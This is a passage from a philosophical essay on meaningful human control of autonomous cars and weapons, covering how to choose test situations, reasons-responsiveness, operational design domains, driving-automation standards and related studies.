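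The philosopher who proposed this definition thinks that control over the risk is all the control the commander needs to be responsible. The argument relies on an analogy with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The commander's intentions may be much better than the killer's, so he may not deserve blame. He still has to answer for taking the risk, just as the head of a mountain rescue team has to answer for sending rangers on a dangerous climb in which one of them dies.

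This makes control easy to achieve. A commander who doesn't know how the weapon behaves in poor light controls the risk as fully as one who has studied it for a year, because either could have kept it on the ground. They differ in what they knew or should have known. The defence of the commander's responsibility includes this point, along with the claim that a commander can foresee mistakes, partly because armies test new weapons before using them. But those tests can't cover every situation, so we still have to decide which situations the commander should have found out about. The definition doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't specify what counts as "relevantly similar".

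### An algorithm that searches nearby

A tester who wants to compute an answer has to define similarity. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, describes a procedure for finding evidence, after an accident, about whether an autonomous agent was acting in order to cause the harm. The procedure concerns intention rather than control, but it has to construct situations close to the actual one, so it shows what the nearest-world answer involves in practice.

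In the example, a car on a simulated street hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk. A parked truck has blocked the view, and a puddle has made part of the road slippery. Cano Córdoba models the street as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions open to the car in each, and the probability of every state that might follow. The model has about 120,000 states.

At each moment before the collision, software calculates three probabilities of hitting the pedestrian: for the car as programmed, for the most dangerous driving policy in a permitted set, and for the safest. The gap between the most dangerous and the safest policy is the car's *agency*, or how much difference its choices could make. The *intention quotient* describes where the actual car falls within that gap:

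intention quotient = (actual − safest) ÷ (most dangerous − safest)

If the safest policy would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.2, the most dangerous with 0.8 and the actual car with 0.7, the agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Cano Córdoba averages both figures over the whole sequence of events. The average quotient gives more weight to moments when the car could make more difference. If it is at least 0.75, it counts as evidence that the car was acting towards the collision, and if it is at most 0.25, as evidence that the car was not. Both conclusions also require an average agency of at least 0.5. Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary.

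In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency was only 0.18. Even the safest driver could have done little on that road with that truck in the way, so the accident alone was not enough to support a verdict. The procedure then adds similar situations, five at a time, until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit.

Cano Córdoba offers three ways to find situations close to the actual one. An expert can propose questions, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. A tester can keep the movements of the car and the pedestrian fixed and vary features of the background, each within a permitted range. Or the tester can choose a single measure of distance between states and admit any sequence that stays within a set distance of the original at every step. If the tester has no such measure, software can derive one from the model by treating two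 states as close when the same actions lead to similar results with similar probabilities. These distances take a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain why two states count as close.

In the experiment, the slippery stretch, which had begun at 20 metres, could begin anywhere from 10 to 30. The road could be more or less slippery, the pedestrian more or less wary of traffic, and the truck present or absent. With 20 added situations, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, which counted as evidence that the car was acting towards the collision. This was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian whenever it could. A cautious car scored 0.14 after 25 added situations, which counted as evidence against intention. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian stayed at about 0.53, and the procedure reached its limit of 100 situations without a verdict.

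These results show that testing nearby situations can reveal differences between cars that the accident itself does not. They are weaker evidence of how well the procedure would work on a real crash, because Cano Córdoba designed the cars and the accident to illustrate the procedure.

Giving each feature its own range avoids having to weigh metres against millimetres of rain. But someone still has to choose the limits, and in this case that choice probably determined whether there would be a verdict at all. The situations with high agency were mostly those with less slippery roads, a clear view and a bolder pedestrian. If the tester had kept the truck where it was and allowed only slightly less slippery roads, the average agency might never have reached 0.5.

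The procedure would also need one important change before it could be used to test for control. It adds only situations that end in a collision. That makes sense for studying how the car behaved before the collision, but a test of responsiveness also needs situations in which the car should have stopped and did.

### Close, likely and grave

In the experiment, the software drew the added situations evenly from the permitted ranges, so a value that rarely occurs on a real street could appear as often as a common one. How close a situation is to the actual one doesn't determine how probable it is, so a test that keeps to close situations may miss common ones.

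Suppose a car has just stopped properly on a dry afternoon in a town where it rains one day in three. By Lewis's criteria, a rainy afternoon is a fairly distant possibility, because weather takes days to develop and rain would require differences from our world across a large region. Yet the car will probably encounter rain within the week. A stone flying up and cracking the camera at the worst moment is a very close possibility, because it requires only a tiny departure a second earlier, but it may not happen to that car in a hundred years.

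How close a situation is to the actual one also differs from how much is at stake in it. Lewis gives little or no weight to approximate similarity "even in matters that concern us greatly", which is right for his purposes. If a guard's finger slips on a launch button, war may follow, and a theory should not treat that war as a remote possibility merely because it would be terrible. But a situation is also no closer because many lives depend on it. A car may respond well in every situation close to an ordinary drive and still fail when a crowd is running from a burning building. That failure seems to matter more than stopping slightly late for a pigeon, even though the situation with the pigeon is closer to the ordinary drive.

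A tester can correct for this by giving extra weight to situations that are likely or grave. This is sensible, but the tester is then no longer choosing situations by how close they are to the actual one.

### Two measures, two verdicts

Even a tester who cares only about closeness has to choose how to measure it. Suppose a woman in a light coat uses a crossing one evening, under a street lamp, and two different cars would each stop for her. The tester considers two variations. In one, the lamp has failed. In the other, a boy in a dark coat and hood crosses instead, two metres further on, with a scooter.

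| Version of the evening | Changes to the street | Share of the camera picture that changes | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp has failed | 1 | 60% | drives on | stops |
| The boy crosses | 5 | 3% | stops | drives on |

One reasonable measure of closeness counts the changes to the street. If the tester includes every situation within two changes of the actual one, the test covers the failed lamp but not the boy, so car A fails and car B passes. Another reasonable measure compares what the camera receives. If the tester includes every situation that alters less than a tenth of the picture, the test covers the boy but not the lamp, so car A passes and car B fails.

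There are reasons to use either measure. Accident investigators often ask what single thing would have had to be different, and a bulb can fail on any night. But the software receives only the picture, and a boy who fills 3 per cent of it changes it less than sudden darkness does. Better information about the cars would not help the tester choose between the measures, because the table already contains everything the cars would do. She could include any situation that is close by *either* measure, and both cars would then fail. That is more cautious, but it still depends on which measures she thought of and where she set the limits.

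### Why nearness still matters

Giving up on closeness for these reasons would be a mistake, because Nozick had a good motive for it. If every possible error counted, nobody would know anything about the world around them. For example, if I were a brain in a tank, fed false experiences, I would still believe I was reading a book. Nozick thought I can still know I am reading, because the tank is too remote a possibility to matter.

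Control likewise should not be judged by failures in remote situations. Any driver would lose control on a steep enough sheet of ice, but she can still be in control on a dry road. If a car stops for a pedestrian in town, it would be odd to say that nobody was in control of it because it would have failed on a mountain pass in a blizzard. That failure is a good reason to keep the car off the pass, but it is little evidence of whether someone was in control in town. An investigator also has reason to consider situations close to the actual event, because responsibility is for that particular event.

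Small changes also make it easier to tell what the system was responding to. If a tester removes only the pedestrian and the car no longer stops, the car was very probably responding to the pedestrian. If the tester had also changed the weather, the road and the time of day, she would not know which change made the difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and a tester can demonstrate much more about situations close to the actual one than about every possible situation.

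These arguments work best after something has happened. An authority deciding whether to allow a new car on the road has no accident or successful stop to start from. It can choose a set of typical situations and test others close to each, which is probably a good method, but the result then depends mostly on which situations it chooses. A thousand crossings taken from a year of traffic will include rain and darkness, so the authority doesn't have to count a wet or dark crossing as close to a dry, sunny one. If all thousand come from sunny afternoons in July, the car could pass without being tested on a wet road.

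## Who decides which situations are relevant?

Nearly everybody wants an authority to test cars on wet roads, however much a wet road differs from the actual one, because cars skid in the rain and people get hurt. If that is why the wet road belongs in the test, then relevance depends on what matters to people, and a theory of possible worlds can't determine what is relevant. Someone has to choose the situations and be able to defend the choice.

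### Barns and cardboard children

Philosophers of knowledge met this problem first. On a relevant-alternatives theory, a person knows something if she can rule out the relevant ways in which it might be false, even if she can't rule out the others. In 1976 Alvin Goldman published an example that he credited to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He happens to be looking at a real one, but the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look just like barns from the road. Many people who hear about the fronts say that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, although they would have said he did know if he had seen the same thing in a district without fronts.

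If the fake barn fronts were all in the next valley, and Henry would have driven through it had he turned left that morning, it would be hard to say whether they still mattered. No measure of closeness would settle the question.

The same thing can happen with a machine. Suppose a driverless minibus stops for a child in a small town. Its cameras can't distinguish children from the life-sized cardboard children that a road-safety campaign has put up in another part of the country, so it would brake hard for those too, and standing passengers would fall. The town council is deciding whether to keep the minibus on its own streets. There are no cardboard figures there, so the council can leave them out of its test. The national transport authority has to include them, because it is deciding whether any town may buy the minibus. The two tests differ because they inform different decisions, even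 though the council and the authority agree about everything the minibus would do and neither is mistaken about which worlds are close.

### Vargas on what blame is for

The philosopher Manuel Vargas builds this dependence on purposes into a theory of responsibility. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he argues that praise and blame are justified because they help people become better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. In *Précis of Building Better Beings*, he holds that the capacities needed for responsibility belong to agents in circumstances, so a person doesn't simply have or lack them. He calls this view circumstantialism. For example, a remote supervisor may be able to spot trouble on one screen at 10 a.m. but not on six screens at 4 a.m. On Vargas's view, there is no further question about whether she can spot trouble in general.

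When someone fails to respond to a moral consideration, Vargas judges her capacity by what she would do in other situations. She could have noticed the consideration if she would notice it in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. She could have acted on it if she would notice it, be moved by it and act accordingly in a suitable proportion of them. Vargas uses the purpose of blame to fix the range of situations and the proportion. The right range and proportion are those that a fully informed and rational observer would choose to make people more responsive to moral considerations.

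The range of relevant situations should be neither extremely narrow nor extremely wide. If the test covered only situations identical in every detail to the actual one, and the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, then a person who failed once would fail in all of them, and we could never blame anyone. If the range were extremely wide, even very careful people would constantly be to blame. Between these extremes, a narrow range with a low pass mark might work as well as a wide range with a high one, so there may be no single correct choice.

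An authority that followed Vargas would ask which set of scenarios would lead manufacturers and operators to take proper care. It would include wet roads, because manufacturers who know the test covers wet roads will work on how their cars handle them. It would probably leave out meteorite strikes, since nobody could do much about those. This approach gives the authority a reason for each choice, which similarity alone did not. But the authority would need evidence about how companies react to different tests, and that may be harder to get than evidence about cars.

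### Whittle on what someone can do

Ann Whittle reaches a similar conclusion by considering the word "can". *Freedom & Responsibility in Context, by Ann Whittle* (Vetter, 2022), a review of Whittle's 2021 book, illustrates her starting point with a trombone player stranded on a desert island. The player can truly say that she is able to play the trombone, given her training, and also that she isn't able to, given that there is no trombone. The context determines which facts she is taking into account.

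Whittle argues that this variation carries over to control and responsibility. Moral responsibility requires control, and control centrally involves abilities to do otherwise. If the truth of a claim about someone's abilities depends on the context, the truth of claims about control and responsibility probably does too. An engineer who considers only a driver's eyesight and reflexes might say that the driver could have stopped the car. A judge who also considers that the alarm sounded half a second before the crash might say that the driver couldn't have. On Whittle's view, both could be right.

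Whittle focuses on the sense of "can" in which a person has the ability to do something and nothing prevents her from doing it. Vetter objects that "nothing" is as flexible as "can". It might cover only obstacles within the person, or also those around her, or anything in the history of the world, so someone still has to decide which obstacles count.

The limit might also move whenever somebody changes the subject. In *Non-Relativist Contextualism about Free Will*, Willaschek (2010) criticises two earlier contextualists, John Hawthorne and Steven Rieber, because on their accounts the same action can be free in one conversation and unfree in another. A lawyer could then take away a driver's control by mentioning in court that the driver had a sleepless night. Willaschek proposes that stable social practices, such as attributing responsibility or giving scientific explanations, should fix the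 context, rather than whatever somebody has just mentioned.

Willaschek also describes a "standard" ability, which a person has if, under standard conditions, she could either do something or not do it. For the ability to act on one's considered judgement, these conditions include being sober and not under threat. We have had a long time to work out standard conditions for human drivers, but there is no settled practice yet for deciding whether low sun, or a remote supervisor with six screens, is a standard condition for a driverless car. The people who write the first tests are therefore partly creating the practice that Willaschek would have them consult.

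### "Brake now" and "get home safely"

The choice of situations also depends on whose reasons the system should follow. Under the dual tracking that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require, a system must respond to changes in people's reasons as well as in the facts. A self-driving car should behave differently if its passenger has gone into labour, or if the council has closed the road to cars during school hours, even if the street looks the same.

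To include changes in people's reasons, the tester has to know whose reasons count. If only the passenger's count, she will vary the passenger's hurry, comfort and destination. If the council's count too, she will add road closures and new speed limits. If the residents' count, she might add a wish for quiet nights. The definition in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires only that the reasons be human ones. A system can meet it without always following its operator, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators.

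Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worry that leaving "relevance" vague invites arbitrary design choices. They rank reasons by how closely the reasons influence the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake or to steer right, are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home, are more complex and take effect through proximal ones. Laws and social norms are more distal still. The ranking depends only on the order of the reasons, not on the length of the delay before the system responds. A Mars vehicle may respond to a steering command from Earth after 14 minutes, but the intention to avoid a crater is still more proximal than the plan for the day's journey.

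Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it. A first test could check whether the car responds to the driver's intention to brake now. The driver presses the brake pedal in every situation, while the tester varies the speed, the road surface and whether the automation is on. The Tesla would probably have done well, since they think it would have stopped in time if the driver had braked.

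The driver also intended to get home safely, and he had that intention whether or not he touched the controls. A test of whether the car responds to that plan must therefore include situations in which he does nothing because he is distracted or trusts the car too much. The car could pass by detecting the lorry, or by detecting that the driver was not reacting to its warnings and slowing to a stop at the side of the road. The Tesla did neither. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, because a car that follows a driver's plans as reliably as current cars follow the pedals would need better automation.

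The second test also includes situations in which the driver's actions conflict with his plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a car that follows a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Lucy is driving this car home herself in thick fog, straight towards a wreck she can't see. The car takes over and swerves, because she wants to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with the car on autopilot. He knows he should stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

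A tester who considers only the reasons of the people in the car would approve of the car's response to Lucy but count its response to John as a failure. If the law's reasons count too, the car would fail if it let John drive on. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend building John's car, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. Their scale puts the reasons in order, which makes such disagreements easier to state, but the tester still has to decide which reasons count.

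### When people are wrong about their reasons

So far, the driver's "reasons" have been things he intends or plans. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that these are the wrong things to track. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and she doesn't want to get wet. If it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can also know the facts but misjudge which actions those facts favour. Both kinds of mistake can affect distal plans as well as proximal intentions.

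Veluwenkamp's argument relies on the theories of responsibility from which the tracking condition comes. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will give her a high. But she isn't in control, because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. Reasons-responsiveness must therefore mean responsiveness to normative reasons, not just motivating ones. Veluwenkamp concludes that the tracking condition must also require responsiveness to normative reasons if its plausibility is to come from those theories.

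If a tester cares only about the driver's motivating reasons, she can vary what he believes and wants, and check that the car does as he wishes. If she cares about normative reasons, she also needs situations in which he is wrong. He might reverse out of his drive without knowing that a toddler is behind the car. A car that reverses follows his motivating reasons but fails the test. Or he might see a cyclist and wrongly think that being late justifies squeezing past her. By the normative standard, the weapon that obeys an unlawful commander would presumably fail too, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as meeting the condition.

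The tester now has to know what people have good reason to do, not just what they want. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has very good reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that a person's right to choose his own destination is a weighty normative reason. That is plausible, but a tester who doubts it will mark the journey differently from one who accepts it.

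Veluwenkamp also points out that under some moral theories, the question of whose reasons count does not arise. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everyone. If a pedestrian's suffering is a reason not to drive on, it is a reason for the passenger, the designer and the council. The tester then needs only one list of reasons, though she still has to decide what goes on it.

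### When the reasons leave the answer open

Even a complete list might not determine what the system should do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz about someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. One career need not be better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it usually doesn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages may have good reasons to negotiate and good reasons to punish, and no amount of information or computing power would reveal a single best response.

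Restricting the test to normative reasons doesn't help, because normative reasons themselves often leave a choice open. The scale from proximal to distal reasons might help if it gave each reason a numerical value, but Kozlovski objects that this would mean inventing a unit of measurement where there may be none. The objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who care only about relative position. But relative position can't decide between competing reasons that are equally distal, as they may be when two patients need the same organ.

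A test should include situations with no agreed answer, such as which of two patients should receive an organ, because a hospital will encounter them and the system can still get them badly wrong. But if the tester insists on one correct answer, a system that recommends patient A over patient B will pass or fail depending on which patient she prefers. She can instead use checks that don't require her to know who should receive the organ in the original case. For example, she can change patient A's surname and check that the recommendation stays the same, or make it certain that A's body would reject the organ and check that the system now recommends B.

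She can also check what the system tells the doctor. Kozlovski argues that a doctor can't properly answer for the recommendation if the system mentions only that A is younger, because other factors favour B. The doctor also needs to know what trade-offs the system's designers built in. Some theorists think systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski warns that this could make the systems much less useful if the cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a reason to leave at least some of these choices to people. She thinks a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason for it. The person loses that opportunity if a system silently picks an option.

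The test should include situations with several acceptable responses. Because these are easier to pass, the tester should report them separately so that they don't inflate the overall score.

### Choosing the situations that the system passes

If relevance depends on people's purposes, a manufacturer can choose purposes that suit its product. Suppose a company tests its car in 1,000 situations and the car fails in 60. The sun is low and straight ahead in 80 of the situations, and these account for 50 of the failures. If the company decides that low sun is not relevant and removes all 80, the car passes in 910 of the remaining 920, and its success rate rises from 94 to almost 99 per cent. The company could achieve much the same by narrowing the car's operational design domain after seeing the results. An opponent of driverless cars could instead lower the success rate by testing only in low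 sun.

Contextualism seems to make it easier for a company to leave low sun out of the test, since the company can claim that it was speaking in a different context from its critics. But the choice of situations depends on moral and practical reasons, and a company can still choose badly. Its wish for a higher score doesn't justify excluding low sun. There are good reasons to include it, since the sun is low twice on every clear day and a pedestrian can't do anything about a car that fails to detect her.

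One remedy is to have someone independent choose the situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect pilots to check, or have others check on their behalf, that an aircraft's automation will let them do what they ought to do. It makes sense that those others should not profit when the aircraft passes. Independence removes a motive for choosing badly. But a car company's engineers usually know most about where the car is weak, so an independent tester without access to their records may miss the situations that matter most.

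Another remedy is to involve the people the system affects. A woman who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet may think of a situation the engineers missed. People who have to live with a risk also have a claim to a say in whether anyone tests for it. But somebody must first decide who is affected, which raises the original problem again, and the people who come to a public meeting may not be the ones most at risk. Affected people may also disagree with each other. For example, residents may want the car to wait for every hesitant pedestrian, while passengers on a bus behind it may want it to move on.

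Testers can also choose the situations before anyone knows the results, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. The company could not then have dropped low sun after seeing the failures. But a company that knows the test in advance can build a product to pass it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the standard laboratory test and reduce their emissions only during it. Testers can guard against this by publishing the rule for choosing situations and keeping the particular situations secret.

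These measures work better together than separately, but they all concern the procedure, and a fair procedure can still produce a poor selection. It therefore also helps to ask of each exclusion whether the company would have left the situation out even if the car had passed in it. A company that sells cars only in Singapore has the same reason to leave out snow however well its cars handle it. The company that removed low sun, however, would surely have kept it if the car had done well.

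### Does responsibility come in too early?

The choice of situations can become circular because responsibility is part of the definition of meaningful human control. If a tester chooses situations by asking when we would hold someone responsible, she can't then use the test's result to justify holding that person responsible.

*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory*, a critique of Vargas, develops this objection with the example of a teacher who wants to know whether a disruptive boy could have behaved better. On Vargas's view, she must set the range of situations so that the answer is yes for the kinds of pupils whom blame tends to improve. She therefore has to find out first whether blaming boys like him works. Once she knows that, she can decide whether to blame him, and the test adds nothing. The order of explanation also seems backwards. We normally think someone must be free before we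 may blame him, but here the boy counts as free because blaming people like him is good policy.

A government could make the same mistake with machines. If it wanted operators to pay for crashes, it could choose a set of situations that makes them count as in control, and then cite their control as the reason they should pay.

The objection is much weaker when the purpose determines only which situations are tested, and the result still depends on the system's behaviour. An aviation authority chooses the emergencies in a pilot's examination based on what passengers need, but a candidate can still fail to land the aircraft. The authority's reasoning would be circular only if it chose the emergencies to ensure that certain candidates passed.

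It is also not circular to define something by the role it plays. Whittle defines control partly by the abilities that typically accompany it, and Vetter compares this to defining "gene X" as the part of the human genome that is typically responsible for being tall. The gene stays the same even though what counts as tall varies with context. Vetter uses this comparison to argue against Whittle that control might not vary with context even if its definition contains words that do. The comparison also suggests how a definition that mentions responsibility could identify something that engineers can then study without referring to responsibility. This works only if such an underlying feature exists, which is easier to believe about height than about control.

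Veluwenkamp's proposal would remove more of the circularity. Some defenders of the tracking condition use it to identify who is responsible, by asking whose reasons the system follows. Veluwenkamp would use only the tracing condition for this. Testers could then choose situations by considering what pedestrians, passengers and others have good reason to want from the car, and investigators would look separately for a person who meets the tracing condition. But the investigators would still have to decide which situations that person should have asked about, which is already partly a judgement about responsibility.

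## Can the test stop at the conditions the system was designed for?

Car makers already write down the conditions in which they expect their automation to work. If a tester uses that list as the set of scenarios, nobody has to measure the distance between possible worlds or decide what blame is for. The people responsible for a car would also know in advance which situations they should ask about.

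### What a design domain contains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The definition comes from standard J3016 by SAE International, an engineering body. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, quotes the 2018 edition. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, gives two examples. A slow shuttle's ODD might be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's might be four-lane divided motorways in dry weather only.

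ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets out how to write an ODD under three main headings: scenery (whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The limits should be measurable. If a system can handle only light rain, for example, its ODD should specify less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Conditions can also depend on each other, as when a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 in rain.

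The specification for an imaginary town minibus might look like this:

- **Roads:** one mapped route on local roads, 6 km long
- **Light:** daylight, or street lighting after dark
- **Weather:** dry, or rain of less than 2.5 mm an hour; no snow or ice
- **Speed:** up to 36 km/h in dry weather and 25 km/h in rain
- **Road users:** pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles
- **Connection:** a working radio link to a remote supervisor

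Two of ISO's rules make it risky for a manufacturer to define its operational design domain (ODD) vaguely. If the manufacturer lists a general condition such as "rain", the ODD covers all rain, including a cloudburst. If it names a zone, the ODD covers everything inside that zone except what the manufacturer explicitly excludes. For example, an ODD defined as "the town centre" includes sheep on the road unless the manufacturer rules them out.

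J3016 ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and a Level 5 system has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD). A test limited to the conditions such a system was designed for would still have to cover every road in any weather.

### From conditions to scenarios

An ODD describes conditions but not what anyone does in them, so engineers must add behaviour to create a test. They begin with a functional scenario, which describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van in front of the minibus. A logical scenario describes the same situation with quantities and gives a range for each. The minibus might be travelling at 10 to 36 km/h, and the pedestrian might appear 5 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as 36 km/h and 25 metres on a dry road.

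If the tester tries 10 speeds, 15 distances, 5 intensities of rain and 4 walking speeds, that one sentence about a pedestrian produces 10 × 15 × 5 × 4 = 3,000 concrete scenarios, most of which she would probably run in simulation. ISO also requires testers to check how much of the ODD their scenarios cover. If the car's ODD included rain, this check would show that the authority that tested it at a thousand crossings on sunny July afternoons had left rain out.

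No vehicle could pass every concrete scenario. Suppose the minibus is travelling at 36 km/h (10 metres a second), takes one second to start braking and then slows by 5 metres a second every second. It travels 10 metres before it brakes and another 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 20 metres to stop. It will stop for a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead but hit one who steps out 15 metres ahead.

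UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for approving cars with automated lane keeping, requires that the activated system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The test therefore covers foreseeable situations, and the system passes if it causes no preventable collisions in them. The regulation's guidance treats a collision as preventable if its model of a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it.

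The result depends on which driver is used in the model. If a careful human needs 20 metres to stop the minibus, the collision at 15 metres counts as unpreventable. But software that reacts in a fifth of a second would need only 12 metres, and it seems wrong to excuse a vehicle for a collision it could have avoided. The word "reasonably" also leaves room for judgement about which situations a manufacturer should have foreseen.

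The first version of the regulation limited the domain to speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems of all kinds was due for adoption in June 2026.

### Control by choosing the surroundings

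The best reason to stop at the design conditions is that people can control a machine by controlling where it works, as planners do when they keep cyclists out of a self-driving car's lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a second way to achieve meaningful human control, alongside making the machine itself more responsive. A lift, for example, doesn't have to detect people underneath it, because locked doors keep them out of the shaft. A test with someone in the shaft would reveal a weakness in the lift's sensors that has little bearing on whether anyone controls the lift.

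A limited domain also makes the tracing condition easier to meet. An engineer may understand quite well what a complicated system does on 6 km of mapped road, even though nobody can understand what it would do everywhere.

Roorda, whose view Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, similarly argues that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. If commanders properly follow a targeting procedure such as NATO's, they will use the weapon only in circumstances where it can behave as they intend. If they use it in other circumstances, responsibility traces back to that decision. Peter Asaro and others disagree, and insist that a human must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

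Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon: how accurate and powerful it is, whether civilians may be present, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require a general to consider all this, but it doesn't ensure that the general can judge it correctly.

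Other proposals specify the limits more directly. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the work of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who use the term "boxed autonomy" when a human confines a weapon to an operational box. They also propose if-then rules that set the kind of human control a weapon needs according to its mission, where it is used and how it works. For example, a rule might allow a ship's missile defence to work under supervision on the open sea, but require a human to approve every attack in a town.

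*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and human supervision and timely deactivation of all other autonomous weapons. The committee's 2021 recommendations would also restrict the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation.

Duration matters because a check of the area becomes less useful as time passes. Suppose a commander confirms that there are no civilians within 3 km of a depot, then activates a weapon there that can't recognise civilians. Someone walking at 5 km/h could reach the depot from 2.5 km away in half an hour, or from 30 km away in six hours. If we consider only people on foot, the check gives the commander good grounds for a half-hour operation but not for a six-hour one.

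To prepare commanders, Devitt suggests an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Military decision-makers would use it to authorise an autonomous system's actions before an operation that is too fast or too slow for people to follow. They would first work with the system in exercises and simulations, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones. This answers part of Saxon's worry, since commanders would have seen how the weapon behaves, but only in the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

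### Where a system ought to work

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a hammer to explain why their moral ODD covers where a system ought to work as well as where it can. A person can drive nails with a hammer or injure someone with it. We know by common sense which use is acceptable, and the user is responsible for the other, unless the hammer is faulty and its head comes off.

The right use of a complex system is often less obvious. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say the moral reasons relevant to an automated car would include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and making older people more independent. For software that screens job applicants, the employer may want to reduce discrimination, while the applicants may want a say in how they present themselves. These reasons can conflict, so designers need to consult the people concerned.

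A moral ODD can exclude situations that the system handles well. An employer might decide that software should not rank job applicants by their facial expressions, even if it does so very well. A moral ODD can also be a reason to keep difficult situations in. If a town buys the minibus so that older residents can get about by themselves, a domain that excludes rain and darkness would leave many of them at home in November.

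Engineers can enforce physical limits. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are much harder to enforce, because morally relevant features are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that "the boundaries of the moral ODD will remain blurred". They conclude that humans should decide when a system may go beyond its moral ODD, and that checking whether it has stayed inside requires deliberation and can't be a simple yes-or-no test.

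An unclear domain boundary matters less for choosing test scenarios than for running the system. A tester who isn't sure whether a situation belongs in the domain can include it and report the result separately. Testing an unnecessary scenario takes some time, but omitting a necessary one could hide a fault.

### The same domain with different control

Even a precise ODD leaves out the driver's role, which ISO does not include in the definition. J3016 doesn't fill this gap. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which ISO and SAE published in 2021 as the equivalent of the current J3016, defines a system's level by the role that its designers expect each party to play. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Two cars can therefore have the same level and ODD even if people find one much easier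 to control.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a driver and a car to share the steering. In haptic shared control, both could turn the wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. In traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver turned the wheel hard enough, and began to take it back about a second after the driver eased off. George and colleagues gave both modes the same moral ODD, so they did not ask the drivers about it.

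They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community in Delft. Each sat in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and drove about 1.4 km along a two-way country road, once manually and four times in each automated mode. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. In every automated run the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning, so the driver had to intervene. After each run the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

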